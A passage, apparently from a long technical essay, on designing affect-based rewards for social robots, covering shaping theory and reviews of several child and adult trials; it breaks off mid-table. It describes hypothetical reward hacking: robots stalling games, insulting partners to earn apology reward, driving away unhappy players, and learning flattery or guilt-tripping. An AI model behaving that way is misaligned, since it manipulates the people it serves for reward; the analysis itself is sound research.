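A designer who can't name a price may still know what would be unacceptable. The two rewards can then stay separate. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of learning, in which the reward is a list of numbers with one for each objective. One option is to maximise the first while holding the second above a floor $c$:

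$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[A] \ge c$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over games that the robot plays with policy $\pi$. The minimum can apply to either quantity. For example, a robot for people with brain illnesses has to stay competitive, so it could try to please its partners as much as possible while winning at least 40% of its games.

A floor can pick out styles of play that no weight will. Imagine three policies with these averages per game:

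| Policy | Task reward | Affect |
|---|---|---|
| Relentless | 4 | −0.6 |
| Even-handed | −1 | 0 |
| Indulgent | −4 | 0.6 |

Under a weighted sum, the scores of the relentless and indulgent policies always average zero, so at least one of them always scores zero or higher. The even-handed policy scores $-(1-w)$, which is negative for every $w$ below 1, and at $w = 1$ the indulgent policy beats it. Raising $w$ therefore switches the robot from the relentless policy to the indulgent one, and no value of $w$ makes it choose the even-handed policy.

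If the designer requires an average affect of at least 0 and maximises the task reward, the even-handed policy is the best of the three. But a robot that plays half its games relentlessly and half indulgently also averages an affect of 0, and its average task reward is 0, compared with −1 for the even-handed policy. A floor on the average therefore favours a robot that humiliates one child and lets the next one win. To rule this out, the floor has to apply to every game, or at least to every partner.

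Programs commonly enforce a floor on affect by adjusting the weight $\lambda$ during training, raising it while affect is below the floor and lowering it when affect is above. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but the right floor still depends on the scale used to measure affect. On the Social Reward Function, clips that people had labelled neutral averaged −0.087, so a floor of zero would require affect above the neutral average.

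In robotics, constraints usually concern safety. Akalin and Loutfi find that safety constraints seem to get little attention in social robotics, because most trials take place in laboratories where a researcher can step in. If robots played unsupervised with children or patients, no researcher would be there to do so.

### Rewarding a good mood or an improving one

So far, $A$ could be a single reading at the end of the game. But most affect signals arrive continuously, so the designer must choose between rewarding the level of the partner's mood at each step and rewarding its change.

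Rewarding the level gives the robot a reason to keep a cheerful partner at the table. Suppose that Pepper is one move from winning, $w$ is 0.5, and affect reward stops when the game does. Winning now earns 2.5. If the robot first makes a remark that keeps the partner at mood $m$, it earns $0.5m$ and then the discounted win, so the remark is worthwhile when

$$0.5\,m + \gamma \times 2.5 > 2.5$$

With Pepper's discount factor of 0.7, $m$ would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible on this scale. With a discount factor of 0.99, anything above 0.05 is enough. The same comparison holds after every remark, so a robot with a faintly smiling partner should go on chatting and never make the winning move. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 was the obvious cure for a robot too hurried to be polite, and here it produces a robot that won't finish. Pepper's penalty for repeating an action would stop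 the chatter once the robot ran out of fresh remarks, and adding more remarks, as the proposal recommends, would postpone that moment. (All this assumes that the designer has switched off Pepper's look-ahead rule, which would force the win.)

A high discount factor $\gamma$ also has an advantage. Kingsford points out that unpleasant feelings are sometimes worth having for what follows, as in hard exercise, and suggests that a robot could learn this because it is built to maximize total reward over time. Whether it can learn this depends on $\gamma$. For example, frustration in the middle of a game may make the ending satisfying, but a smile five actions after a frown counts 17% as much as the frown when $\gamma$ is 0.7, compared with 95% when it is 0.99.

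The theory of rewarding change comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help a program learn faster, and asked which extra rewards leave the best policy as it was. Their answer uses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number attached to each state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

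$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be the partner's mood. Over a game of three actions, the extra rewards add up, with their discounts, to

$$[\gamma\Phi_1 - \Phi_0] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi_2 - \Phi_1] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi_3 - \Phi_2] = \gamma^3\Phi_3 - \Phi_0$$

Each mood in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. The same happens in a game of any length $n$:

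$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

$\Phi(s_0)$ is the partner's mood when the game starts, which the robot cannot change. Everything else depends on $\Phi(s_n)$, the potential when the game ends.

If the designer sets that final potential to zero whatever the partner's face shows, the extra reward adds the same constant to every policy, so the best policy stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before it, but no step follows the last one to do this. This invariance appeals to most engineers, and *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists it among the desirable properties of a reward. But it defeats the purpose for a robot that should please people. Pepper might learn faster with the extra reward,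 but its best policy would still be to win as quickly as possible.

If the final potential is the partner's actual mood, the robot is rewarded for the mood in which the game ends. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) makes the general point that the leftover term depends on the agent's actions, because they influence the state in which it finishes. Suppose the potential is the partner's mood multiplied by $k$. At the last action, a win that leaves the partner at −0.5 is worth $5 - 0.35k$ and a draw that leaves the partner at 0.5 is worth $1 + 0.35k$, apart from a term that both share. The draw is better once $k$ exceeds 5.7. This threshold is higher than the earlier value of 4 because the final mood is discounted by one more step. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves the final potential above zero to speed up learning, accepting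 the risk that the best policy will change.

Because of the cancellation, the affect reward depends only on the partner's mood at the end. A robot could annoy its partner for eight moves, cheer them up on the ninth and earn the same affect reward as one that was pleasant throughout. But it couldn't earn more by repeating the cycle. Lowering the mood from 0 to −1 earns −0.7 and raising it back earns 0.7, for a total of zero. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that going round in a loop gains nothing under this kind of reward.

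The protection disappears if the designer rewards improvements in a partner's feelings but ignores declines. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes the standard cautionary example of an agent that drove in circles because it earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away. A social robot rewarded in the same way could learn to insult its partner so that it can earn reward by apologising.

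Most social robots that learn from changes in a partner's mood use the plain difference between the mood before and after, without multiplying the later mood by the discount factor $\gamma$. The intermediate moods then no longer cancel completely when the discounted rewards are added up. With $\gamma = 0.7$, 0.3 of each one's value remains, so the robot also gets a weaker reward for the level of mood itself.

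Akalin and Loutfi describe a chess companion for children by Leite and colleagues. Its reward was the change in the estimated probability that the child was in a positive mood, from before to after each supportive action. The robot learned with a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among a few options and shifts towards those that have been rewarded. The algorithm judges each action by its immediate reward, not by the total over a whole game. The mood estimate drew on the child's smiles and gaze, and also on who was winning. Including who was winning did no harm while the robot could only choose how to encourage the child. If the same reward had also controlled its chess moves, the robot could have raised the estimate by giving away pieces, even if the child smiled no more than before.

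The robot also has to credit a change in mood to the right action, which is difficult because people take time to react. For their service robot, Tseng and colleagues modelled the delay with a gamma distribution (a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero) and spread each piece of feedback over the actions that might have prompted it, and the robot collected more reward as a result. Without such a correction, Pepper would credit a laugh that arrives one action late in noughts and crosses to the wrong action, such as saying "your turn".

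### Getting the robot to vary its remarks

Giving the robot more remarks to choose from doesn't by itself produce variety, because a policy like Pepper's always picks the one with the highest value. If three jokes had average affect rewards of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.45, the robot would always tell the first.

Designers can add an entropy term, which rewards the policy for being unpredictable:

$$r + \alpha H, \qquad H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

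Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, and $H$ is largest when all actions are equally likely. For a single choice, the best policy then picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\alpha}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's value. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, Pepper would tell the three jokes 41%, 34% and 25% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, it would tell the first joke 88% of the time. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 hardly affects the moves, because a move worth one point less than another is about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less likely to be picked.

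But choosing jokes at random doesn't ensure variety. With probabilities of 41%, 34% and 25%, the robot tells the same joke twice in a row about a third of the time, because its choice doesn't take the last joke into account.

Novelty bonuses reward actions that the program has rarely tried. According to Akalin and Loutfi, Martins and colleagues used a bonus of this kind to make a robot investigate how new actions affect its user. The bonus helps the robot find good jokes that it might otherwise never try. However, such bonuses normally shrink as actions are repeated, so after thousands of training games the bonus is small for every joke, including those that a new partner has never heard.

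If the bonus doesn't shrink, it competes with the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) aims to stop bonuses like this from changing which policy is best. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to shrink the extra reward until it has no effect by the end of training. Both suit a designer who wants variety only while the robot is learning. If the robot should stay varied afterwards, the bonus has to change its final behaviour.

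Some rewards with similar names have the opposite effect. Qureshi and colleagues used an "intrinsic" reward to train a Pepper robot to greet people. A network predicted whether the person would make eye contact, smile or shake hands, and the robot earned 1 when all three predictions were right and lost 0.1 when all three were wrong. A familiar greeting with a predictable response would therefore earn a high reward.

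The most direct remedy is to record in the state which jokes this partner has heard. The program can then learn that the first joke earns 0.50 when it is new and perhaps 0.10 when repeated, which makes the second joke the better choice after the first has been told. No bonus is needed, and the robot varies its remarks only as far as its partners tire of repetition. Ten yes-or-no entries for ten jokes would add little to Pepper's 73 inputs, but they create 1,024 combinations for each position on the board. The robot also has to recognise its partner between games, and it needs training data from people who have heard the jokes before, which first meetings can't supply.

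Pepper's −5 penalty for repeating an action within a game is already a crude way to reward variety. Extending it across games would be a mistake, because the robot would lose points for saying hello again or for taking the centre square in two games in a row.

### Three partners at one table

With several players, the designer also has to decide whose feelings count. In *Towards Learning How to Properly Play UNO with the iCub Robot*, Barros, Wermter and Sciutti (2019) plan a robot that plays the card game UNO against three people. The iCub, a child-sized humanoid, would choose a card together with a facial expression and a body movement. They propose to train it with three rewards: one for winning, one for keeping the group's affective state positive, and one for both. They expect the third to produce the most human-like play.

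The paper describes a plan and reports no results. It gives no weight for the third reward and doesn't define when a group counts as positive if one member is miserable. This problem arises in UNO because some cards make the next player draw four more. Suppose such a card moves the victim's mood to −0.8 and amuses the other two players, moving their moods to 0.5 each, while an ordinary card leaves everyone at 0.

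| Rule for the group | Harsh card | Ordinary card | Favoured card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.2 | 0 | Harsh |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0 | Harsh |
| Worst-off player | −0.8 | 0 | Ordinary |

The sum and the mean of players' moods rank outcomes the same way while the number of players is fixed, but they can differ when someone can leave. If three players have moods of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the mean rises from 0.43 to 0.6 when the third quits, while the sum falls from 1.3 to 1.2. A robot rewarded for the mean therefore gains by driving away anyone less cheerful than the rest. If it is rewarded for the sum, it gains from a player leaving only when that player's mood is below zero.

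The worst-off rule bases the reward on the unhappiest player. This protects that player, but it makes the reward depend heavily on the software that reads faces. If the software wrongly detects a frown on 10% of faces, at least one of three contented players will appear unhappy 27% of the time, and that one reading will set the reward.

Kingsford suggests a compromise, originally for weighing satisfaction across a whole society. The program passes each person's total through a curve that flattens for gains and steepens for losses, then adds the results. With the curve $f(x) = 1 - e^{-x}$, the two amused players contribute 0.39 each and the victim −1.23, so the harsh card scores −0.44 and the ordinary card scores higher. Because the curve applies to each person's total over time, the robot could still play a harsh card against someone who has been enjoying the game. The worst-off rule, applied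 to every moment, would hardly ever allow harsh cards, and UNO would lose much of its point without them.

### Mood as something the robot can see

A robot's program can use affect in its reward, in the state from which it chooses actions, or in both.

| | Affect not in the reward | Affect in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Affect not in the state** | Plays and talks the same way whatever the partner feels (Pepper) | Learns which remarks please people on average |
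| **Affect in the state** | Can use the partner's mood to win | Can learn what pleases a partner who is in a particular mood |

A robot can observe its partner's mood without being considerate. Barros and colleagues chose UNO partly because reading and even manipulating the other players' feelings is an important part of its strategy. In their plan, the network that chooses the iCub's actions always receives the group's mood as input, and only the reward changes. Under the first reward, the robot could learn to fluster players because flustered players make mistakes.

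A robot that can't detect its partner's mood can earn less reward, because it has to choose the action that works best on average. Suppose a joke earns 0.4 from relaxed partners and −0.2 from frustrated ones, while encouragement earns 0.1 and 0.3. If half the partners are frustrated, encouragement averages 0.2 and the joke 0.1, so the robot encourages everyone. A robot that could detect mood would joke with the relaxed partners and encourage the frustrated ones, averaging 0.35.

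Akalin and Loutfi describe a joke-telling robot by Weber and colleagues that used the listener's affect in both its state and its reward. The state consisted of the probabilities that the listener was laughing and smiling, and the reward was the average of those signals from the punchline onwards. The robot chose among sounds, grimaces and three types of joke.

Potential-based rewards need mood in the state for another reason. The potential is a function of the state, so two moments with the same state get the same potential, even if the partner is smiling in one and scowling in the other. A designer could apply the formula to mood only if the 73 numbers in Pepper's state included a reading of the partner's face.

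Using the same detector to choose the robot's actions and to score their effects makes the detector's mistakes harder to notice. If the software misclassifies concentration as anger, the robot will interrupt a player's thinking to comfort them. If the player then looks up, puzzled, and the scowl disappears, the software will record an improvement. A separate measure, such as the player's own rating after the game, could reveal the error.

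## Robots that learned from people's affect in classrooms and laboratories

Several research groups have trained physical robots with children or students, using a reward based on their affect. The robots played board games, practised vocabulary, and told stories and jokes. A trial supports Cuayáhuitl's proposal more strongly if the measured affect rose, if something else the designers wanted rose with it, such as learning or self-reported enjoyment, and if the researchers judged success by something other than the signal they had rewarded. A robot trained on a smile detector should score well on that detector, so another measurement is needed to find out whether its partners had a better time.

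### Support at the chessboard

In *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction*, Leite, Castellano and colleagues (2014) evaluated the chess companion that chose its supportive actions with a bandit algorithm, using the change in a child's estimated mood as the reward. They measured the robot's social presence (roughly, the feeling of being in someone's company), the children's engagement and how supported the children felt. A strength of the study is that these outcomes differ from the reward signal.

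*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports a preliminary study with 40 children, which found that the robot's empathic behaviour had a positive effect on them. This does not show that the robot's learning helped, because a robot that picked its supportive remarks at random would also be empathic. Evidence for the learning would have to show that choosing remarks by reward works better than choosing them at random.

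### A teammate for Spanish words

A second trial did compare a learning robot with one that had the same repertoire but did not learn. *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) gave preschool children a teammate called Tega, a furry robot the size of a teddy bear with a phone for a face. Each child worked with Tega to help an animated toucan on a tablet travel to Spain. The toucan taught the Spanish words, and Tega gave scripted hints and praise. Tega also reacted whenever the child finished a task or ran out of time, and the learning algorithm controlled only this reaction.

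Tega could react in six ways or not at all. Its options included an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!", a thoughtful remark about a heavy suitcase, a laugh, and a yawn followed by "I'm tired." It chose according to one of 24 states, which combined three levels of the child's valence, two levels of engagement, whether the child had touched the tablet in the last five seconds, and whether the last answer was right. Commercial software on a second phone estimated valence $v$ (from −100 to 100) and engagement $e$ (from 0 to 100) from the child's face. The reward was

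$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{v+100}{2} + 0.6\,e$$

Because the formula halves valence to fit it onto a 100-point scale, one point of engagement is worth three points of valence. The extremes show what that means:

| The child's face, according to the software | Valence | Engagement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted and fully engaged | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral and fully engaged | 0 | 100 | 80 |
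| Miserable and fully engaged | −100 | 100 | 60 |
| Delighted and not engaged | 100 | 0 | 40 |

The robot receives more reward when a child is miserable but fully attentive than when a child is delighted but inattentive. That ranking may be defensible for a tutor, but a designer who copied the formula to keep game players happy would be rewarding the robot more for their attention than for their happiness.

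The algorithm, SARSA, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ and updates them much as Pepper's program did, except that it uses the value of the reaction the robot actually made next in place of the best available one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ began at 0.5 and fell to 0.1 over seven sessions. Tega chose three-quarters of its reactions at random in the first session, half in the second and a quarter from then on. The table of estimates initially favoured reactions that mirrored the child's mood. Gordon and colleagues kept the table at its starting values for the comparison group.

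Thirty-four children aged three to five from three classrooms joined a two-month trial. Seven completed fewer than three sessions. Another nine were still learning English and did not follow the robot's spoken directions. That left nine children with the learning robot and nine with the fixed one.

Between the first and last sessions, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one (p = 0.025). Most of that 25-point gap comes from the fixed robot's group. The 7-point rise has a standard error of 6, so it could easily be chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first session or in the last, which leaves open the possibility that the fixed robot's group happened to start out more cheerful. The result is better explained by the learning robot preventing a decline in children's mood than by it making them happier.

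Engagement had most of the weight in the reward, but it hardly changed in response to the robot. When Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each non-verbal behaviour, only the yawn changed engagement significantly, lowering it. Valence rose after the yawn, a nod, an interested lean forward and a cheerful noise, and dropped sharply after a display of sadness. The researchers then predicted that learning would affect valence but not engagement, and tested valence. They report this openly, but it means they chose the outcome after seeing which signal had changed.

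The learned policies differed greatly from child to child, and Gordon and colleagues take this as a sign that Tega had personalised its behaviour. Some of the difference must be noise, because the policies had not settled by the seventh session, and two copies of the algorithm that each try reactions at random for several short sessions will end up with different tables even if they face identical children. The part of the table for children in a bad mood barely changed for any child because the software never detected a lasting bad mood, so Tega didn't learn how to comfort an unhappy child.

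A simpler explanation may be that the nine children with the learning robot stayed more cheerful because it was less predictable, regardless of what it had learned about them. If the fixed robot followed its table without random tries, it mirrored the child in much the same way for two months, while the learning robot kept surprising the children. A third group with a robot that reacted at random would have distinguished the effect of learning from that of unpredictability.

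Both groups got their words from the same toucan, and children learned some of them, mostly those the game repeated most often, such as "blue" and "monkey". Gordon and colleagues do not compare word learning between the two groups. The main result is therefore a change in valence, measured by the same face-reading software that supplied the reward.

### Smiles and the scripted dice

Ahmad, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots*, checked their robot's effects with hand-coded video but had no comparison group. The robot, Nao, played snakes and ladders with 24 children aged 10 to 12, once a week for four weeks. Each time a snake came up, Nao taught a word of ROILA, an artificial language for talking to robots, and it later tested the children on the words.

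At each notable event in the game, Nao chose a supportive, a competitive or a neutral remark. Supportive remarks pointed out that the child could still win. A competitive one began, "A snake near 100, I feel happy you might lose today". Many remarks also drew on the robot's record of earlier games. The reward for a remark was the sum of four parts, each worth 0.25 or nothing:

- the child looked at the robot for more than half of the remark;
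- software classified the child's expression as happy;
- the child said something afterwards;
- the child waved or made a fist.

Only the second part has much to do with pleasure. A child who glares, shakes a fist and shouts at the robot earns 0.75, while one who smiles at it quietly earns 0.5.

The algorithm was a bandit called Exp3. It gives each of the $K$ options a weight $w_i$ and picks option $i$ with probability

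$$p_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of choices it makes at random. After a reward $x$, it updates the weight of the option it chose:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\cdot\frac{x}{p_i}\right)$$

Dividing the reward by $p_i$ compensates for how seldom Nao picks some options. A reward of 0.5 counts as 5 for a type of remark that Nao makes 10% of the time, and as about 0.6 for one it makes 80% of the time.

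Ahmad and colleagues fixed the dice in advance for convenience, because Nao's remarks had to match the events. Every child won the first and third games and lost the second and fourth. This also produced the study's most useful data for considering a robot that controls the result. The times below are average seconds per game, and each game took about ten minutes.

| Session | Result for the child | Smiling | Looking at the robot | Speaking | New words remembered (of 6) |
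|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 40 | 172 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 2 | Loss | 30 | 171 | 16 | 5.6 |
| 3 | Win | 53 | 173 | 17 | 5.7 |
| 4 | Loss | 31 | 258 | 20 | 4.6 |

Children smiled for about 47 seconds on average in the games they won and 31 in the games they lost. Of the two winning sessions, the first and the third, only the third differed significantly from the losing sessions, and four sessions are too few to separate the effect of winning from everything else that changed from week to week. Still, smiling rose and fell with the luck of the dice and did not increase steadily as the robot learned.

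The dice also made it hard for the robot to learn which remarks worked. Exp3 as used here has no state, so it can't account for whether a child is winning. If children smile more in the third week because they are ahead, the algorithm credits whichever type of remark the robot favours that week. In the third session Nao mostly made supportive remarks, but by the end of the fourth, after a loss, neutral remarks had the highest weight. This is weak evidence that children prefer a robot that says "it's ok, keep playing" to one that encourages them, and Ahmad and colleagues did not ask the children which they liked.

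The robot also did not adapt to individual children. A single game gives the algorithm only about 36 remarks per child, too few to learn from, so the researchers pooled the data from all 24 children to train one policy. They argue that this policy learned what works for most children in a game with fixed events. Their argument is reasonable, but this is a weaker aim than learning each child's preference.

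The time children spent looking at the robot, Nao, was flat for three weeks and then rose by half. Ahmad and colleagues suspect it rose because the children knew they were meeting Nao for the last time. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers compared these figures with those from an earlier trial in which the robot followed fixed rules. Children looked at the learning robot far longer, but they spoke and gestured less, and smiling did not differ significantly. The earlier trial took place at another school, with two sessions a week and the robot in a different posture, so even the difference in looking is hard to interpret.

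Vocabulary scores were almost the same in the two trials, at roughly five words out of six. During the tests the robot used the same algorithm with a different reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This ties the reward to what a teacher wants, but there was no sign that it helped. The study's measurements were better than those of Gordon and colleagues, because people watched the videos and timed the smiles, glances and words by hand. They also counted more kinds of smile and gesture than the software could. But the robot's reward was built on these same behaviours, and all of them could fail to reflect a child's enjoyment.

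### A robot that learned what got a laugh

In the joke-telling trial, adults also gave their opinions of the robot. For *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) had 24 students listen to Reeti, a robot with a movable face, in two sessions of 25 actions each. Reeti learned from the listener's smiles and laughter in one session and chose its actions at random in the other. Half the students had the learning session first.

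The robot Reeti had 108 jokes of three types, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds. It chose a category or a combination of categories and then picked at random within it, which kept it from repeating its best joke. It tried each category once and after that chose the one with the highest estimated reward 90% of the time. The reward counted smiles and laughter only from the punchline to the end of the action, so it missed some listeners who got the joke late and laughed during the next action.

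The estimates came from a very small formula with two learned weights for each category:

$$Q(s,a) = \omega_{a,1}\,P_{\text{smile}} + \omega_{a,2}\,P_{\text{laugh}}$$

Weber and colleagues wanted Reeti to be able to treat an unamused listener differently from one who was already enjoying the show, but the formula as written mostly prevents this. If the listener isn't laughing, the second term is zero, and the category with the largest first weight has the highest estimate whether the smile is faint or broad. Only the balance between smiling and laughing can change which category that is. Adding a constant to each category's estimate would have fixed this.

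Over all the data, the learning robot got no more amusement from people than the random one. The average difference was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.016. (The paper prints a p-value of .022 beside these figures, which would normally count as significant. It doesn't fit them, and the text itself says that there was no effect.)

The evidence for the learning robot comes only from the first session, in which the 12 students who heard it were more amused than the 12 who heard the random one (p = .02, d = 0.87). The difference between the groups persisted in the second session, after they had swapped robots. Weber and colleagues infer that first impressions last, so a robot stays funny if it starts well and can't recover if it starts badly.

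It seems at least as likely that one group happened to contain more people who laugh easily. That group would look more amused in both sessions whichever robot it heard, which is the pattern in the data. The two groups had rated their own sense of humour about equally, but those ratings are weak evidence of how readily they laugh aloud at a robot in a laboratory. Having every student hear both robots guarded against this problem, and dropping the second session removes that safeguard. Measuring the students' laughter during a few minutes of an ordinary recording beforehand would have given a baseline.

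The students did not favour the learning robot either. Asked which version they preferred, 54% chose the one they had heard second and 25% the one they had heard first. They rated the random robot funnier on some questionnaire items. Weber and colleagues suspect that people liked its variety. This is plausible given Reeti's record, because the reward led the learning robot to find what made people laugh and then do it more and more. In 88% of its sessions, the learning robot used a single category at least seven times out of 25, compared with 17% for the random one. In half of its sessions, it used one category ten times or more.

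This finding is awkward for Cuayáhuitl's proposal, because he wanted both more variety and a reward for happiness. Here the reward reduced the variety that the designers had supplied. Random choice within categories wasn't enough to restore it, and the narrowing showed within 15 minutes.

### Gains in vocabulary

The best evidence that learning robots can produce a worthwhile benefit comes from a trial that did not rely on affect alone. *A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) describes this three-month trial in schools with 67 children aged four to six, all bilingual or learning English. Child and robot told each other stories. The algorithm trained a separate policy for each child to choose the robot's next story, with harder or easier words and sentences. "Model-free" means the algorithm learned directly from what happened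 after each choice, without first building a model of how the child would respond.

Park and colleagues compared these children with a group whose robot followed a fixed curriculum and a group with no robot. The children with the personalised robot were more engaged, learned and retained more of the target words, and used more of the target sentence structures than the others did. A robot that merely learned to elicit the right expressions from children would be far less likely to improve their vocabulary scores than their measured engagement.

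The contribution of the affect signals is less clear. The robot selected stories to improve both each child's engagement and their progress in language. Matching a story's difficulty to a child's level is a well-tried way to teach, and it might have produced the same gains without the affect signals. To test this, the trial would have needed a fourth group, with a robot that adapted to children's progress but not to their facial expressions.

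Chen (2018), in *Adaptive Role Switching in Socially Interactive Agents for Children's Language Learning*, used reinforcement learning to decide when a robot should act as an expert and when as a novice in a word game, so as to help children learn best. Sixty children played with a robot that was always the expert, one that was always the novice, or one that switched. The children with the switching robot consistently learned and retained words better, so the adaptation seems to have helped. But children in all three groups had a very positive experience of the game, so affect would have been a poor guide to which robot taught best.

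Adaptation doesn't always help, even when the robot asks people how they feel. *Consistent guidance, happier learners* describes a later trial by the research institute Science of Intelligence, in which Pepper taught vocabulary to 120 people. Some versions of the robot adjusted the number of hints to each learner's performance and self-reported enjoyment. Others gave a hint after every mistake, or only said whether the answer was right. The institute calls the findings surprising and, in its headline, credits consistent guidance with making learners happier. Because the learners reported their own enjoyment, a misread face can't explain the result. People may dislike help that comes and goes for reasons they can't see.

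### Smiling because the robot is watching

In the trials above, the children and students mostly reacted as they would have anyway. Li and colleagues studied what happens when people know that a program is using their expressions. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 used a method called TAMER to train a simulated agent, not a physical robot, to play a version of the video game *Mario*. In TAMER, the trainer presses a key to approve or disapprove of what the agent has just done. The agent learns to predict these judgements and takes the action it predicts the trainer will like best.

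Li and colleagues told some museum visitors that their facial expressions, as well as their key presses, would train a game-playing agent. Only the key presses did, because reading faces live in a busy museum was too unreliable. The researchers then trained a neural network on video of 498 visitors to predict from a face whether the person was pressing the key for approval or disapproval. The network did better with people who believed that their faces counted, since they tended to exaggerate their expressions. The study also varied whether visitors received competitive feedback on their agent's performance, and those who did were more expressive. In a later simulation, an agent learned to play from the predicted feedback alone.

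In this study, a smile means "good move", so the work belongs to the tradition of using affect to teach a task. It measures the agent's success by its play and doesn't measure whether anyone had fun. The exaggeration still matters for a social robot, because once partners know that Pepper earns points for smiles, some will smile to train it or to be kind to it. Those smiles give the software a cleaner but less direct signal, since they are messages to the robot and may not reflect how the person feels.

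Li and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Knox and others made their agent behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback dropped off, as it tends to during training. The trainers responded with more feedback, but the agent ended up worse at its task. The researchers imposed that rule themselves, but a robot rewarded for the quantity of its partner's reactions could learn to do the same by trial and error. Nao's reward for speech and gestures carried this risk, since it was the same for a protest as for a compliment.

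### Remarks and results

The affect reward could not change who won in any of the trials with a physical robot. The chess companion's reward controlled only its supportive behaviour, and Nao's dice followed a script. Tega was on the child's side, and the remaining robots told jokes and stories or taught words. If these trials support the proposal at all, they support only the part about what a robot says, because they did not test deliberate losing. Judging from the snakes and ladders figures, if Nao had been able to choose the dice rolls as well as its remarks, letting the child win would probably have been one of the easier ways to earn the quarter-point for a happy face.

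The robots' designers had also written nearly everything the robots could say. Tega had recorded phrases, Nao had three stored classes of response to each event, and Reeti had its 108 jokes. A short list keeps learning feasible, because the algorithm tries the same option many times and can average out errors from a noisy camera. It also limits the damage, since at worst the reward makes the robot overuse a remark that a person has approved. A robot that composes its remarks with a language model has no such list. Each sentence may be new, so there is little to average over unless the program groups sentences by type or adjusts the model that writes them. Such a robot could say something that fits the moment, which the scripted ones often couldn't. It could also learn to use flattery, or guilt-inducing pleas for one more game, that nobody wrote.

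## Studies in which only the reward was changed

The classroom and laboratory trials did not compare different rewards, so they can't show how much of a robot's behaviour came from the design of its reward. To find that out, researchers have to change only the reward and keep the robot and its available actions the same. One group did this in a shopping mall and another in cafeterias and common rooms.

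### A guide with six ways of speaking

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) placed Sota, a 28-centimetre humanoid with a childlike appearance, beside the floor maps of a Japanese shopping mall. Over 12 days, it gave directions and chatted in more than 1,400 encounters. A language model from the GPT-4 family wrote its sentences, and the learning algorithm chose only the style, once at the start of each encounter. There were six styles, few enough to try each many times, and each combined a slow, normal or fast speaking rate (0.8, 1.2 or 1.6 times the speech software's standard rate) with an instruction to the language model to be concise or detailed.

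Song and colleagues ran the robot under three rewards, each worth 1 for success and 0 for failure:

- **Rating:** the visitor gave a satisfaction score of at least 6 out of 7 on a tablet afterwards.
- **Goodbye:** the conversation ended properly, with a farewell or thanks.
- **Two turns:** after Sota's greeting, the visitor spoke, Sota replied and the visitor spoke again.

Of the three measures, the rating is the closest to happiness because visitors reported how satisfied they were, but none is an affect signal. Three of the researchers watched the encounters live on video and decided the goodbyes and turns by majority vote.

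### How Thompson sampling chooses

The robot learned with Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that tries uncertain options more often than ones it has good reason to think are bad. It works in four steps:

1. For each style $a$, the program keeps two numbers, $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_a$, which usually start at 1. They define a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Its average is $\alpha_a/(\alpha_a+\beta_a)$, and it narrows as evidence accumulates.
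2. When a visitor arrives, the program draws one random success rate from each style's curve.
3. Sota uses the style with the highest draw.
4. After the encounter, the program adds 1 to that style's $\alpha_a$ for a success or to its $\beta_a$ for a failure.

A style with few trials has a wide curve, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is tried again. Song and colleagues planned five trials of every style before the algorithm began choosing. Under the goodbye reward, normal concise speech succeeded in four of these trials and fast detailed speech in none. Starting from 1 and 1, their curves then average 0.71 and 0.14, and the fast detailed draw is higher than the normal concise one in only about one of every 130 pairs of draws. The algorithm used fast detailed speech only three more times.

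### What each reward favoured

Each reward ran for about 480 encounters, including the opening trials.

| Style | High rating | Goodbye | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% of 44 | 33.3% of 96 | 59.6% of 198 |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% of 39 | 0% of 9 | 25.0% of 8 |
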